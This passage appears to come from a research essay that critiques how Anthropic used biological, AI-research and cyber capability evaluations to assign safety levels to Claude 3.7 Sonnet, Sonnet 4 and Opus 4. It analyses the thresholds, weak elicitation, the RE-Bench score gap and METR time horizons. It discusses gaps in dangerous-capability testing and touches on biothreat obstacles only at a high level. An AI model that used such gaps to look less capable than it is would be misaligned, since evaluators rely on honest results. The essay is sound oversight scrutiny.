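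In the same post, Greenblatt said he was "quite skeptical" that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4 and other models weaker than Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. He argued that the real risk was poorly understood and that models already far exceeded expert virologists on some of the best available tests.

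## June 2025: the complaint that no result was named that would rule danger out

On 9 June 2025, eighteen days after Anthropic released Opus 4, Zach Stein-Perlman published a fuller argument against the Sonnet 4 decision. He runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety. His post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), also criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He wrote that all three companies published test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but usually didn't explain why the results supported that conclusion, even though many of the scores looked high.

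### Stein-Perlman's case on biology

Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic had listed thresholds for many of its biological tests. He objected that the company mostly hadn't said what the thresholds meant, or which tests were "load-bearing", meaning that the decision depended on them.

The system card supports him on both points. Anthropic wrote that most of its tests were rule-out evaluations, but it described only two of its ASL-3 biology tests that way, the uplift trial and the long-form virology tasks. For the weapons-knowledge questions, the virology questions with images and LAB-Bench, it said only when a model would have "reached" the threshold.

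Opus 4 fell short of the threshold on the knowledge questions and on LAB-Bench. If these were rule-out tests in Anthropic's sense, either result should have cleared the model. Anthropic didn't clear the model, so it either didn't regard them as rule-out tests or didn't trust them. It gave unreliable grading as its reason for distrusting the knowledge questions. It gave no reason in May for distrusting LAB-Bench, and Stein-Perlman noticed that it also didn't mention having retired the test in February.

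The uplift trial is also confusing because Anthropic described such trials as typical of rule-in tests, which are harder to run and have higher bars, but relied on this one to rule out Sonnet 4. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called a set of AI research tests "load-bearing", so it could have marked the decisive biology tests the same way.

Stein-Perlman also argued that Anthropic kept observing that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. This is right, because Anthropic did not know how far Opus 4 was from the threshold, or on which side of it, so a less capable model could still be over it. But Anthropic also had other evidence. The uplift trial compared people using Sonnet 4 with people using no model, and the expert red-teamers judged that Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to increase harm.

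His harshest remark was that at least two thresholds, those for the uplift trial and the knowledge questions, were "absurd". He did not explain why in the post. A footnote referred readers to AI Safety Claims Analysis, a website he was building to examine companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. The published numbers give grounds for objecting to both thresholds, but "absurd" overstates the problem.

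He wanted companies to report their results, explain how they interpreted them and say what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. Better elicitation and real accountability would be harder. In a comment under the post, he was less sure that any of this mattered, because he didn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. Opus 4 is a partial counterexample. Anthropic cited the model's test results when it added protections, but it had planned those protections before it had the final results.

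### Epoch AI's more favourable reading

Four days later, Anson Ho and Arden Berg published the article on biological testing mentioned earlier. Ho works at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and the article appeared in its newsletter. Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had disclosed about their biological tests to see whether the tests measured the danger of amateurs making weapons.

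Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to do this, but also little reassurance. Low scores on the public benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but high scores are ambiguous, because a benchmark almost never captures the complications of real work. By their count, automatically graded question sets of this kind made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

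They judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in turning on ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, because the tests left the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out. They added in a note that one could call Anthropic's exact decision process opaque.

Ho and Berg also gave Anthropic credit for openness. Anthropic reported ten kinds of biological evaluation for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic described each in more detail. Its coverage of the subject had grown from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, about fifteen months later. They found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether those companies had run such tests.

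Ho and Berg reached no verdict on Sonnet 4, but their reasoning makes Anthropic's safety-level decision for that model harder to defend. They were uncertain about Opus 4 partly because models now outscore expert virologists on a difficult practical test, and Sonnet 4 also outscored the virologists.

### Did Anthropic state any criteria?

The complaint about missing criteria can mean that Anthropic stated none, that the ones it stated were unreachable or unexplained, or that it never said how the results combine. Anthropic's published numbers refute the first claim and support most of the other two.

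Anthropic did state some criteria for biology. The Claude 4 card gives two limits for the uplift trial, a lower and an upper bound for the long-form virology tasks, and a threshold for each of the three question sets. Readers can compare the scores with these criteria and see that Opus 4 exceeded the upper bound on one virology task.

Stein-Perlman made this stronger complaint about the other companies. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't say what results would change its mind. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores to human performance. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether the company believed the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger. Ho and Berg also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds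 for individual tests. Anthropic is easier to criticise in detail because it published numbers that critics can check.

### A threshold that needs a score of 125%

Ho and Berg's best-known objection concerns the uplift trial. Anthropic said that uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, so a group using a model would need to average 125% to reach that threshold. Ho and Berg pointed out that this makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores or the rubric.

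The highest uplift that a trial can show is

maximum uplift = highest possible score ÷ control group's average

If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible uplift in May was 4×, and reaching 5× would have required the controls to average 20% or less. A ceiling of 100% seems likely, because Anthropic wrote that it graded these plans by how close they came to a working solution.

Anthropic's other trigger, "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, may not help. Ho and Berg suggested in a note that Anthropic might calculate it as

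raw uplift = (model group's average − control group's average) ÷ model group's average

They found this less natural than subtracting one average from the other, but it would explain why Anthropic put the two figures side by side. When the model group scores five times as much as the controls, the formula gives (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. On this reading, the two triggers are the same condition written in two ways, and both require 125%.

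A fivefold limit is sensible for measuring a small probability. If a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon alone and a 5% chance with a model, the uplift is fivefold and could still rise much further. The problem probably arose when Anthropic applied limits meant for realistic trials to written plans, on which people with only the internet already score 25%.

The error in the 5× limit affects only whether the trial can show that a model has a capability, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require showing that before ASL-3 applies. The Sonnet 4 decision depended on the 2.8× limit, which a group could reach by averaging 70%. Ho and Berg's arithmetic therefore shows that one of the two limits was badly chosen, but not that the trial was useless for clearing a model.

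The 2.8× limit could fail in the same way, though. No model could reach it once the control group averaged about 36%, because 2.8 × 36 is just over 100. If better internet resources raised the control group to that level, every model would pass, including one whose users wrote perfect plans. Anthropic's 2023 baseline should limit this problem if the control group uses only that year's tools. Setting a maximum average score as well as a maximum ratio would remove the problem.

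### A threshold that most experts would miss

The weapons-knowledge threshold of 27 out of 33 questions has a less obvious flaw. A specialist exactly as good as a typical expert in Anthropic's comparison group would give the better answer half the time, and so would win 16 or 17 questions on average. If the questions are independent, that specialist's chance of winning 27 or more is about 1 in 6,000.

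Ties make the threshold easier to meet, because matching the experts counts. If a third of the answers tied and a typical specialist won half of the rest, the specialist's chance of meeting the threshold would rise to only about 4%.

Both Claude 4 models beat the experts on 17 questions, which is about what one would expect from a model that knows as much as the experts do. A beginner with a PhD-level specialist on call would surely get significant help, in the CBRN-3 sense, with the parts that depend on knowledge. So 27 looks much too high as a rule-out bound.

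A high bar has a reasonable defence. The questions cover several areas, and an attacker who lacks knowledge in just one may fail. A single expert might therefore be a poor guide to the whole process, and a model might need more breadth than any one person has. Anthropic made a similar argument in February for the virology questions with images, but did not make it for the knowledge questions in either card.

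A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended high thresholds more generally. The commenter argued that current tests don't require a model to remember much over a long project or keep learning as it works, and that much of the difference between test scores and real usefulness comes from those abilities, so a model should have to score very high before anyone treats it as dangerous. The argument is plausible for a test used to rule danger in but weaker for one used to rule it out, because a test that poorly reflects real usefulness can also miss a model that is useful in ways nobody tested. The same commenter couldn't understand why, on this view, Anthropic had treated the two Claude 4 models differently.

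### Where the numbers came from

The complaint that Anthropic didn't explain its thresholds is correct for nearly all of them. Anthropic attributed the 2.8× and 5× limits to a threat analysis that it didn't publish. It didn't explain how it chose the threshold of 27 out of 33, or the virology bounds of 50% and 80%.

The thresholds for the other two question sets come from published human scores. Those scores measure only how well people do, so they don't establish why a model would become dangerous once it matches them.

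Anthropic's outside experts may have had sound reasons for choosing 50% as the virology rule-out bound, but without an explanation, readers can't tell which departures from it are harmless. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task, and the significance of that score depends heavily on whether 50% marks a real change in what a model can do or is only a convenient round number.

### How the results combine

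The claim that there was no rule for combining the results is the strongest of the three. Anthropic wrote that it based its conclusion about Sonnet 4 on its "comprehensive evaluations", but did not say what it would do when the results conflicted, as they did for both Claude 4 models.

Applying some simple rules to the published results illustrates the problem. Anthropic did not state any of the rules below as its overall test.

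| Possible rule for clearing a model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Matches all three decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one test result falls below its threshold | Clear | Clear | Clear | No |
| Every test result falls below its rule-out threshold | Don't clear | Don't clear | Don't clear | No |
| Uplift is 2.8× or less | Clear | Clear | Clear | No |
| Uplift is well below 2.8× | Clear | Clear | Don't clear | Yes |
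| No long-form virology score is above 80% | Clear | Clear | Don't clear | Yes |
| Expert red-teamers see no meaningful added risk | Clear | Clear | Don't clear | Yes |

The most literal readings of the thresholds don't match Anthropic's decisions. If any single result were enough to clear a model, Opus 4 would have been cleared, and if every result had to clear it, no model would have been. Three rules do match the decisions, but each needs something that Anthropic didn't publish or that its policy doesn't support. The "well below" rule needs a margin, which Anthropic didn't publish. The virology rule would clear a model unless a test had shown it to be dangerous, which reverses the policy's burden of proof. The last rule relies on expert reports that outsiders can't read.

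The agreement between those three rules also counts in Anthropic's favour. The uplift trial, the virology tasks and the experts were its most direct evidence, and all three distinguished Opus 4 from the other two models. Anthropic would have made the same decisions if it had treated any one of the three as decisive.

But these rules would not always give the same answer about the next model. Suppose people using it got an uplift of 1.7× and it scored 85% on a virology task. The uplift rule would probably clear it, and the virology rule would not. If the uplift were 2.6× and the virology score 60%, the answers would be reversed. Without a stated rule, Anthropic could defend either choice in either case by pointing to the test that supported it. That problem remains even if Anthropic made all three of these decisions in good faith and got them right.

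### Anthropic's published reasons

Anthropic's cards contain three reasons for not giving outsiders a complete set of criteria. The first two, which also appeared in February, are that some thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish and that outside partners see the complete assessment. The third is that a whole weapons pathway is too complex to measure with one test, so Anthropic uses several to reach "a calibrated estimate of risk".

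Secrecy is easy to justify for some of this material. A detailed rubric for a biological weapons plan would help someone write one, and a list of the steps at which Claude fails would show an attacker where to look for other help. Ho and Berg accepted that this was probably a valid part of the reason, but doubted that it was the whole explanation, because companies also leave out important facts that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores. Saying that the uplift trial outweighs the virology tasks would be just as harmless.

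Anthropic also withholds safety information for reasons other than danger. It published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and explained that the internal version had more detail on proprietary company information and preliminary analyses, as well as on matters that could help attackers. That report covers the protections, not the tests, so it doesn't show why Anthropic withheld any particular threshold. But it makes it harder to assume that Anthropic made every omission for safety reasons.

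Sharing the full assessment with partners is a better answer, because people outside the company could then have noticed a bad argument. The public still doesn't know whether any of them did. Deloitte, one of the partners, also graded the uplift trial and wrote the knowledge questions, so it was partly assessing its own work. Ho and Berg argued that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger brings extra safety work, and that readers might therefore trust third-party tests more. They found few such tests in public. The British and American government institutes had published evaluations of only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and several unnamed models. A partner could have said whether it agreed that Sonnet 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold without revealing anything about weapons.

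Weighing the evidence together is also sound in principle, since a single pass mark could clear a model that happened to do badly on one test. But a company that does this can still name in advance some results that would decide the question on their own. It could say, for example, that it won't clear a model if the people using it average more than 50% in the uplift trial, whatever the other tests show.

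Anthropic may already have a suitable number, because it wrote that it estimates how often people would succeed in the whole process with and without a model. It could publish the increase it considers acceptable, and its estimate for each model, without saying which steps are hard. These estimates would be very uncertain, and Anthropic may fear that readers would take them too literally. But publishing them would at least show how large a risk Anthropic had in mind when it called Sonnet 4's results acceptable.

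### Whether any written test could rule the danger out

Anthropic might have named no decisive result for the more basic reason that none of its tests could provide one. Ho and Berg took seriously two objections from people who doubt that chatbots make biological attacks much more likely. One is that laboratory work takes physical skill that people learn only by doing it. The other is that making a virus requires well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. Written plans and multiple-choice questions barely test whether a model can help someone overcome either obstacle.

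If the sceptics are right, Anthropic's tests exaggerate the danger, and Sonnet 4 was probably safe at ASL-2 whatever it scored on them. Ho and Berg were not convinced that the obstacles are that large. They noted that virologists don't consider hands-on skill clearly more important than other bottlenecks, and that quite a few people already have access to laboratories.

A trial with novices in a real laboratory would give better evidence but might not settle the question either. Ho and Berg warned that such a trial could overstate a model's help if the task were too simple or the organisers supplied equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. It could understate the help if it ended too soon, or because volunteers are less determined than terrorists.

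These limits excuse Anthropic for being unable to say exactly when danger begins, but they don't help it defend clearing Sonnet 4. A company that doesn't know what result would establish safety has little basis for saying it has obtained that result. The critics' complaint is therefore strongest when limited to Sonnet 4. Anthropic could have answered it by publishing the margin it required, or by saying plainly that it was clearing the model on expert judgement.

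### No reply from a named member of staff

No named Anthropic employee is known to have replied publicly to Stein-Perlman or to Ho and Berg on this point. Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, had 13 comments as of late July 2026, none from anyone identified there as working for the company. Staff may have answered elsewhere, for example on X. The nearest thing to a reply is Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had clearly specified its ASL-4 thresholds, but he made it in the separate argument over ASL-4 and was not discussing what would rule out ASL-3.

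In its September 2025 post on biological risk, Anthropic still did not name a result that would have let it rule out the danger for Opus 4. In a footnote, it said there was "healthy debate" among its staff about the size of the risk and even about whether the company could estimate it meaningfully.

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The safety of those models now depended on stopping extremists from misusing them or stealing their weights. A company still had to show convincingly that a weaker model lacked such capabilities if it wanted to sell that model without the same protections, as Anthropic was doing with Sonnet 4.

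## Ruling out dangerous AI research and cyber capabilities

Anthropic also had to show that each model was far from AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under Anthropic's published criterion, failing a checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks is enough to rule out this threshold. Critics found no such criterion for biology. The dispute over AI R&D-4 is mostly about whether the models really failed those tasks or Anthropic tested them badly.

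The answer mattered most for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, because Opus 4 already had the ASL-3 security that AI R&D-4 requires.

### The two-to-eight-hour tasks

Anthropic used two tests to check whether a model could do such tasks. The first was the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The model receives the report and the relevant code and writes a fix, which automated tests check. Anthropic selected the 42 valid problems that should take an engineer more than an hour and set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50%.

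The second was a METR task in which the model writes an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. An attempt succeeds if it scores at least 80% on a standard measure of accuracy. Anthropic treated a success rate below 20% as ruling out the ability to do tasks that take two to eight hours.

| Test | Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 42 hard problems | Average above 50% | 9.65 solved (23%) | 16.6 solved (40%) | 15.4 solved (37%) |
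| Data deduplication | 20% of attempts succeed | 4 of 30 (13%) | 15 of 46 (33%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |

All three models stayed below the SWE-bench threshold. Some of the 42 problems may take less than two hours, which helps Anthropic's argument, because a model that fails most of the shorter problems will probably fail most of the longer ones. But every problem is a bug fix in Python, and a model that is mediocre at fixing existing code might be better at writing new programs.

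The deduplication result was less certain. Anthropic conceded in February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold "but close to it". A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed four or fewer times in 30 attempts about a quarter of the time (the author's calculation, treating the attempts as independent). Thirty attempts were therefore too few to show that the model was below the threshold.

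In May, both new models crossed the threshold on one of the two tests. Anthropic responded by declaring that test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. Of the two, only SWE-bench could still be used to rule out dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic gained little by retiring the test just after a model crossed its threshold, though the timing looks convenient. Crossing the threshold on one task doesn't show that a model can do a wide range of tasks, and Anthropic still ran the tests for the full threshold on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

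### Tests for the full threshold

The largest of these was a suite of machine-learning problems that Anthropic wrote. Most have reference solutions from experts. Anthropic did not state in the text how many times each model attempted each problem.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 4× to 100×, depending on the version | 72.65× in its best run; below threshold on the hard version | 41.73× in its best run; below threshold on the hard version |
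| Forecasting time series | Match an expert's program | Reached on the easy and medium versions only | Reached on the easy and medium versions only |
| Getting a weaker model to do better at a text-based task | Above 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
| Speeding up language-model training | 4× on average | 2.99× | 1.88× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, easier versions | 1 | 1.25 in one run, generally well below | 0.35 |
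| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of test cases | 64% of basic and 9% of advanced cases | 50% of basic and 17% of advanced cases |

The models crossed some thresholds, mostly on easier versions of the problems or in a single good run. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 also reached the threshold on the robot task. Anthropic explained that Opus 4 remained well below the thresholds on most of the tests. It did not say how many thresholds the model would have to cross, or on which versions of the problems, before Anthropic changed its conclusion.

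A second internal suite, made up of scaled-down research projects like those Anthropic's staff have done, had a clearer rule. Anthropic committed in advance to treating a weighted average below 0.6 as ruling out AI R&D-4. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 0.440, but it is older and generally weaker, so it is unlikely to be better at research. Anthropic suggested that it had tuned the prompts and configuration mainly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it was still investigating when it published the results. If that explanation is right, the new models' scores were too low by an unknown amount, though Opus 4 would have needed to score about 70% higher to reach 0.6.

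Anthropic asked four members of its technical staff to spend more than two hours each trying Opus 4 on their own research. The survey's first condition was that none of them think the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none did. The second was that their median estimate of how much it raised productivity be below 3×. Anthropic reported "some productivity gains" but did not publish the median, so outsiders can check only the first condition. It reported no survey for Sonnet 4.

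Four people is a very small sample. If half of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, four chosen at random would still all have said no about one time in 16. But the survey question matches the threshold almost exactly, and the respondents know what a junior researcher at Anthropic does. I would trust their unanimous answer more than an average over tasks involving robots and compilers, although they work for the company whose model they were judging.

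### The RE-Bench discrepancy

The sharpest criticism of the February results concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. METR alters these problems so that a model can't simply repeat a standard solution. *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of building a language model without using division or exponentiation. Anthropic's scale assigns 0 to a solution supplied to the model at the start and 1 to a human expert's solution.

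Anthropic ran four of the problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24 and its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.21. Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same four problems. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for that model was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

Anthropic wrote that because of "internal infrastructural differences" its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores". It did not give METR's scores or describe the differences. METR may have had better prompts and tools or allowed more time, in which case Anthropic's figures are weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve. The two may instead have calculated their scores differently. Stein-Perlman suspected poor elicitation by Anthropic but acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that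 he had not investigated it.

The discrepancy weakens Anthropic's measurement more than its conclusion. If METR's methods had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as much as its predecessor's, it would have scored between 0.54 and 0.58, well short of the expert's 1. METR published its own evaluation of the model on 4 April 2025, according to its list of posts. An automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, reports that the model matched human experts on some RE-Bench problems when it had enough time, but showed no dangerous ability to act on its own. If the summary is accurate, METR agreed with Anthropic about the danger but not about how far the model was behind the experts.

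Anthropic had said it aimed to reduce the differences in a future release, but in May it left RE-Bench out of its list of tests. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows no section on it either. The problems had not become too easy, since the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only about 62% of the time in METR's later run logs, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* tabulates as successes and failures.

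### One attempt or ten

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On SWE-bench, Anthropic reported the average success rate of a single attempt. In its earlier plans for testing autonomy, it had counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate can probably be easily improved to succeed much more often.

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

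1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. The effect on an average over many problems depends on how the successes are spread. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same 23% chance on each of the 42 SWE-bench problems, three attempts per problem would have raised its expected average above the 50% threshold, and ten would have raised it to about 93%. If it always solved the same 23% of problems and never the others, extra attempts would have changed nothing. The actual spread presumably lies between these two cases.

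Anthropic could have settled this without running another test. It had already run Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 times on the 42 problems and only had to count how many the model solved at least once in ten tries, but it published just the average.

Allowing several attempts can raise a score substantially. Stein-Perlman reported that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic also used repeated attempts to show what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do for customers. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, Anthropic produced one of its published SWE-bench results by generating many answers, discarding those that failed visible tests and submitting the best of the rest, which a developer or someone who stole the model could also do.

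One argument for counting single attempts is that Anthropic's bar refers to doing most of the tasks "reliably". An employee who gets a job right once in ten tries, without knowing which time, is not much use. Repeated attempts help most when a program can pick out the good answer, as it often can with code, and less when a person has to read all ten. Stein-Perlman wrote that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about this. But Anthropic gave credit for one success in up to 30 attempts in most of its cyber tests, and neither system card explained why it counted more strictly for AI research.

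### METR's time horizons as an outside check

METR also estimates each model's 50% time horizon, meaning how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 101 minutes for Opus 4. METR has estimated Sonnet 4's time horizon only on an older set of tasks, at 75 minutes, compared with 86 minutes for Opus 4 on the same tasks.

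These horizons are all below two hours, but a model does not go from success to failure at its horizon. METR fits a curve on which the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The last three columns below illustrate this with the author's arithmetic. They assume that the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, which gives

success rate = horizon ÷ (horizon + task length)

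| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 2-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes (32 to 106) | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Sonnet 4, older tasks | 75 minutes (38 to 132) | 38% | 24% | 14% |
| Opus 4 | 101 minutes (58 to 170) | 46% | 30% | 17% |

On this evidence, Anthropic was right that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do most two-to-eight-hour tasks, since even the top of its interval is below two hours. The answer is less clear for Opus 4, which probably failed most tasks in the range but, at the top of its interval, would succeed on more than half of the two-hour ones. Even then, it would be a long way from replacing a researcher, whose projects last much longer than a few hours.

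The horizons don't support much stronger conclusions than this. METR (2026) warned that they are imprecise and do not measure how long a model can work independently. A 60-minute horizon refers to work that takes a human an hour, which the model may finish in a few minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many of the tasks are unrealistic and that the horizons are far shorter if a model has to succeed 80% of the time.

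One known bias in METR's time horizons favours Anthropic's conclusion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times are probably too long, because the people timed knew less about the work than professionals who do it every day. A task that took them two hours might take an Anthropic engineer one, so the models may have been further from Anthropic's standard than the horizons suggest. But the horizons are based on average success rates, so they don't resolve the objection about repeated attempts.

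### Cyber tests without a threshold

Anthropic confirmed in May that its policy still set no cyber threshold at any safety level, so no cyber test score would have required stronger safeguards under the policy. It nevertheless used the labels "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" for two degrees of cyber danger, roughly help for unsophisticated attackers and help for states.

Most of the tests were puzzles modelled on security competitions, and Anthropic graded them by difficulty. The author calculated the May totals in the table by adding the category scores that Anthropic published. The two releases used different sets of puzzles, so only the two right-hand columns are directly comparable.

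| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges | 13 of 23 | 23 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Medium challenges | 4 of 13 | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Hard challenges | Not run | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Cybench, a public benchmark | 15 of 34 | 22 of 39 | 22 of 39 |
| Three large simulated networks | Completed two | "Generally higher performance", no figures | Not tested |

Anthropic concluded that the Claude 4 models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cybersecurity. The scores are consistent with this, since both models failed most of the medium and hard challenges. But Anthropic gave the least complete results for the network tests, which it had named as its key indicators of catastrophic risk.

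Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed two of the three simulated networks at least once in five tries, using software that handled the low-level steps. For Opus 4, Anthropic wrote only that performance was "generally higher" on all three. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic gave no number and that the result must have been high, given the earlier one. Readers can't tell whether Opus 4 completed the third network or just did better on part of it. Reporting how many of the three networks it completed would have answered that without helping attackers.

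In February, Anthropic had also published a rule for when to run its hardest cyber tests. It would run them if a model solved medium challenges in the network category, the remote server category, and at least one other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved no medium challenges in the network or remote server categories. Opus 4 solved one in each, and others in other categories, so it seems to have met the condition if one success per category is enough. Anthropic ran hard challenges on both new models in May, but it listed none in the network category.

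Anthropic came closest to setting a criterion for safety with the remote-server challenges. In February, it called consistent success on them, "particularly near 100%" of the easy and medium ones, a minimum requirement for meaningful help with cyber operations. Opus 4 solved five of seven and Sonnet 4 three of seven, so both fell short. The same doubt applies to this bar as to the weapons-knowledge threshold, because an assistant that fails two of seven problems may still be very useful on the other five. In May, Anthropic dropped the figure and said only that consistent success was "likely" a minimum requirement.

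The gaps matter more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the ASL-3 protections and did not test on the simulated networks. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post claimed to have found previously unknown software vulnerabilities with Sonnet 4 and blamed the low test scores on poor elicitation. The commenter gave no evidence, but the claim concerns the same weakness in elicitation as the RE-Bench discrepancy.

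## Later evidence and later policy, September 2025 to the end of 2026

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic explained at greater length why it had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It wrote for readers who doubt that a general-purpose chatbot can add much to the danger of biological weapons, and devoted most of the article to arguing that the danger is plausible. It said that a biological attack can spread far beyond its first target, and that some of the materials and equipment that once held amateurs back have become cheaper. It added that a model, unlike a website, can help someone who is stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. Anthropic still classed the risk as low-probability and high-impact.

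Anthropic's best new argument was that newer models were showing "clearer warning signs", based on its own trials. A similar planning experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a language model and plans written with only the internet. The trend is a good reason for precaution, but it doesn't establish how weak the signs would have to be for Anthropic to clear a model.

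Anthropic promised better evidence. It was co-sponsoring a larger study in a real laboratory, through the Frontier Model Forum and with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

### Opus 4 retired without a final determination

Anthropic had said in May that it might lift the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It never announced a conclusion either way, so Opus 4's status remained provisional until Anthropic retired the model. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, Anthropic wrote that, as with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, it had "not determined" whether the model had definitively passed. According to the public summary of its model reports, Anthropic had retired Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by October 2026 (Anthropic (2026)).

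For Sonnet 4, the same summary still gives the 42% average from the uplift trial of the early snapshot. It gives no figure from the further testing that Anthropic had planned.

The wording for later models varied. In the table, CB-1 is Anthropic's 2026 name for roughly the old CBRN-3 threshold.

| Model | Safeguards | What Anthropic said about help for people with basic training |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | ASL-3 | Could not clearly rule it out |
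| Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | ASL-2 | Ruled out the need for ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | ASL-3 | Scored at or below Opus 4.6, which had ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | For CB-1 | "We think it is capable" of significant help |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | ASL-3, for CB-1 | Hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes |
| Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | For CB-1 | Treated as meeting the threshold |

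The entries for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are hard to reconcile. In June Anthropic thought that a mid-range model could give significant help, but in July it wasn't sure that any model could. It still applied strong safeguards to both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

If Anthropic was unsure at the time of the July statement whether its mid-2026 models had passed the threshold, it could hardly have been confident in 2025 that the much weaker Opus 4 had, and Sonnet 4 was weaker still. This supports leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 if the doubt is about the models. But if the doubt is about whether the tests can detect the capability at all, it also undermines Anthropic's claim to have ruled the capability out.

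### Small models and the comparison with Sonnet 4

Anthropic next had to choose a safety level for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model released in October 2025. It said it had ruled out the need for ASL-3 because Haiku 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4 in most test categories. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 scored slightly above Sonnet 4 but clearly below the models under ASL-3. On one task in another evaluation, it scored slightly above other models but far below the threshold of concern.

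Sonnet 4 had therefore become a reference point for safety, although Anthropic had cleared it partly by comparing it with older models. If the margin for Sonnet 4 was too thin, a similar score is little evidence that Haiku 4.5 was safe. The comparison still favoured Haiku 4.5, which was mostly weaker than Sonnet 4, and small improvements from one model to the next can't add up to crossing a threshold while scores are falling.

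A year later Anthropic no longer tried to show that even its smallest model, Haiku 5.5, fell below the CB-1 threshold. It treated the model as meeting CB-1 and ran only automated tests for this threshold, without human participants or outside experts. Automated tests are enough when the model gets the stronger safeguards regardless of the results.

### A trial in a real laboratory

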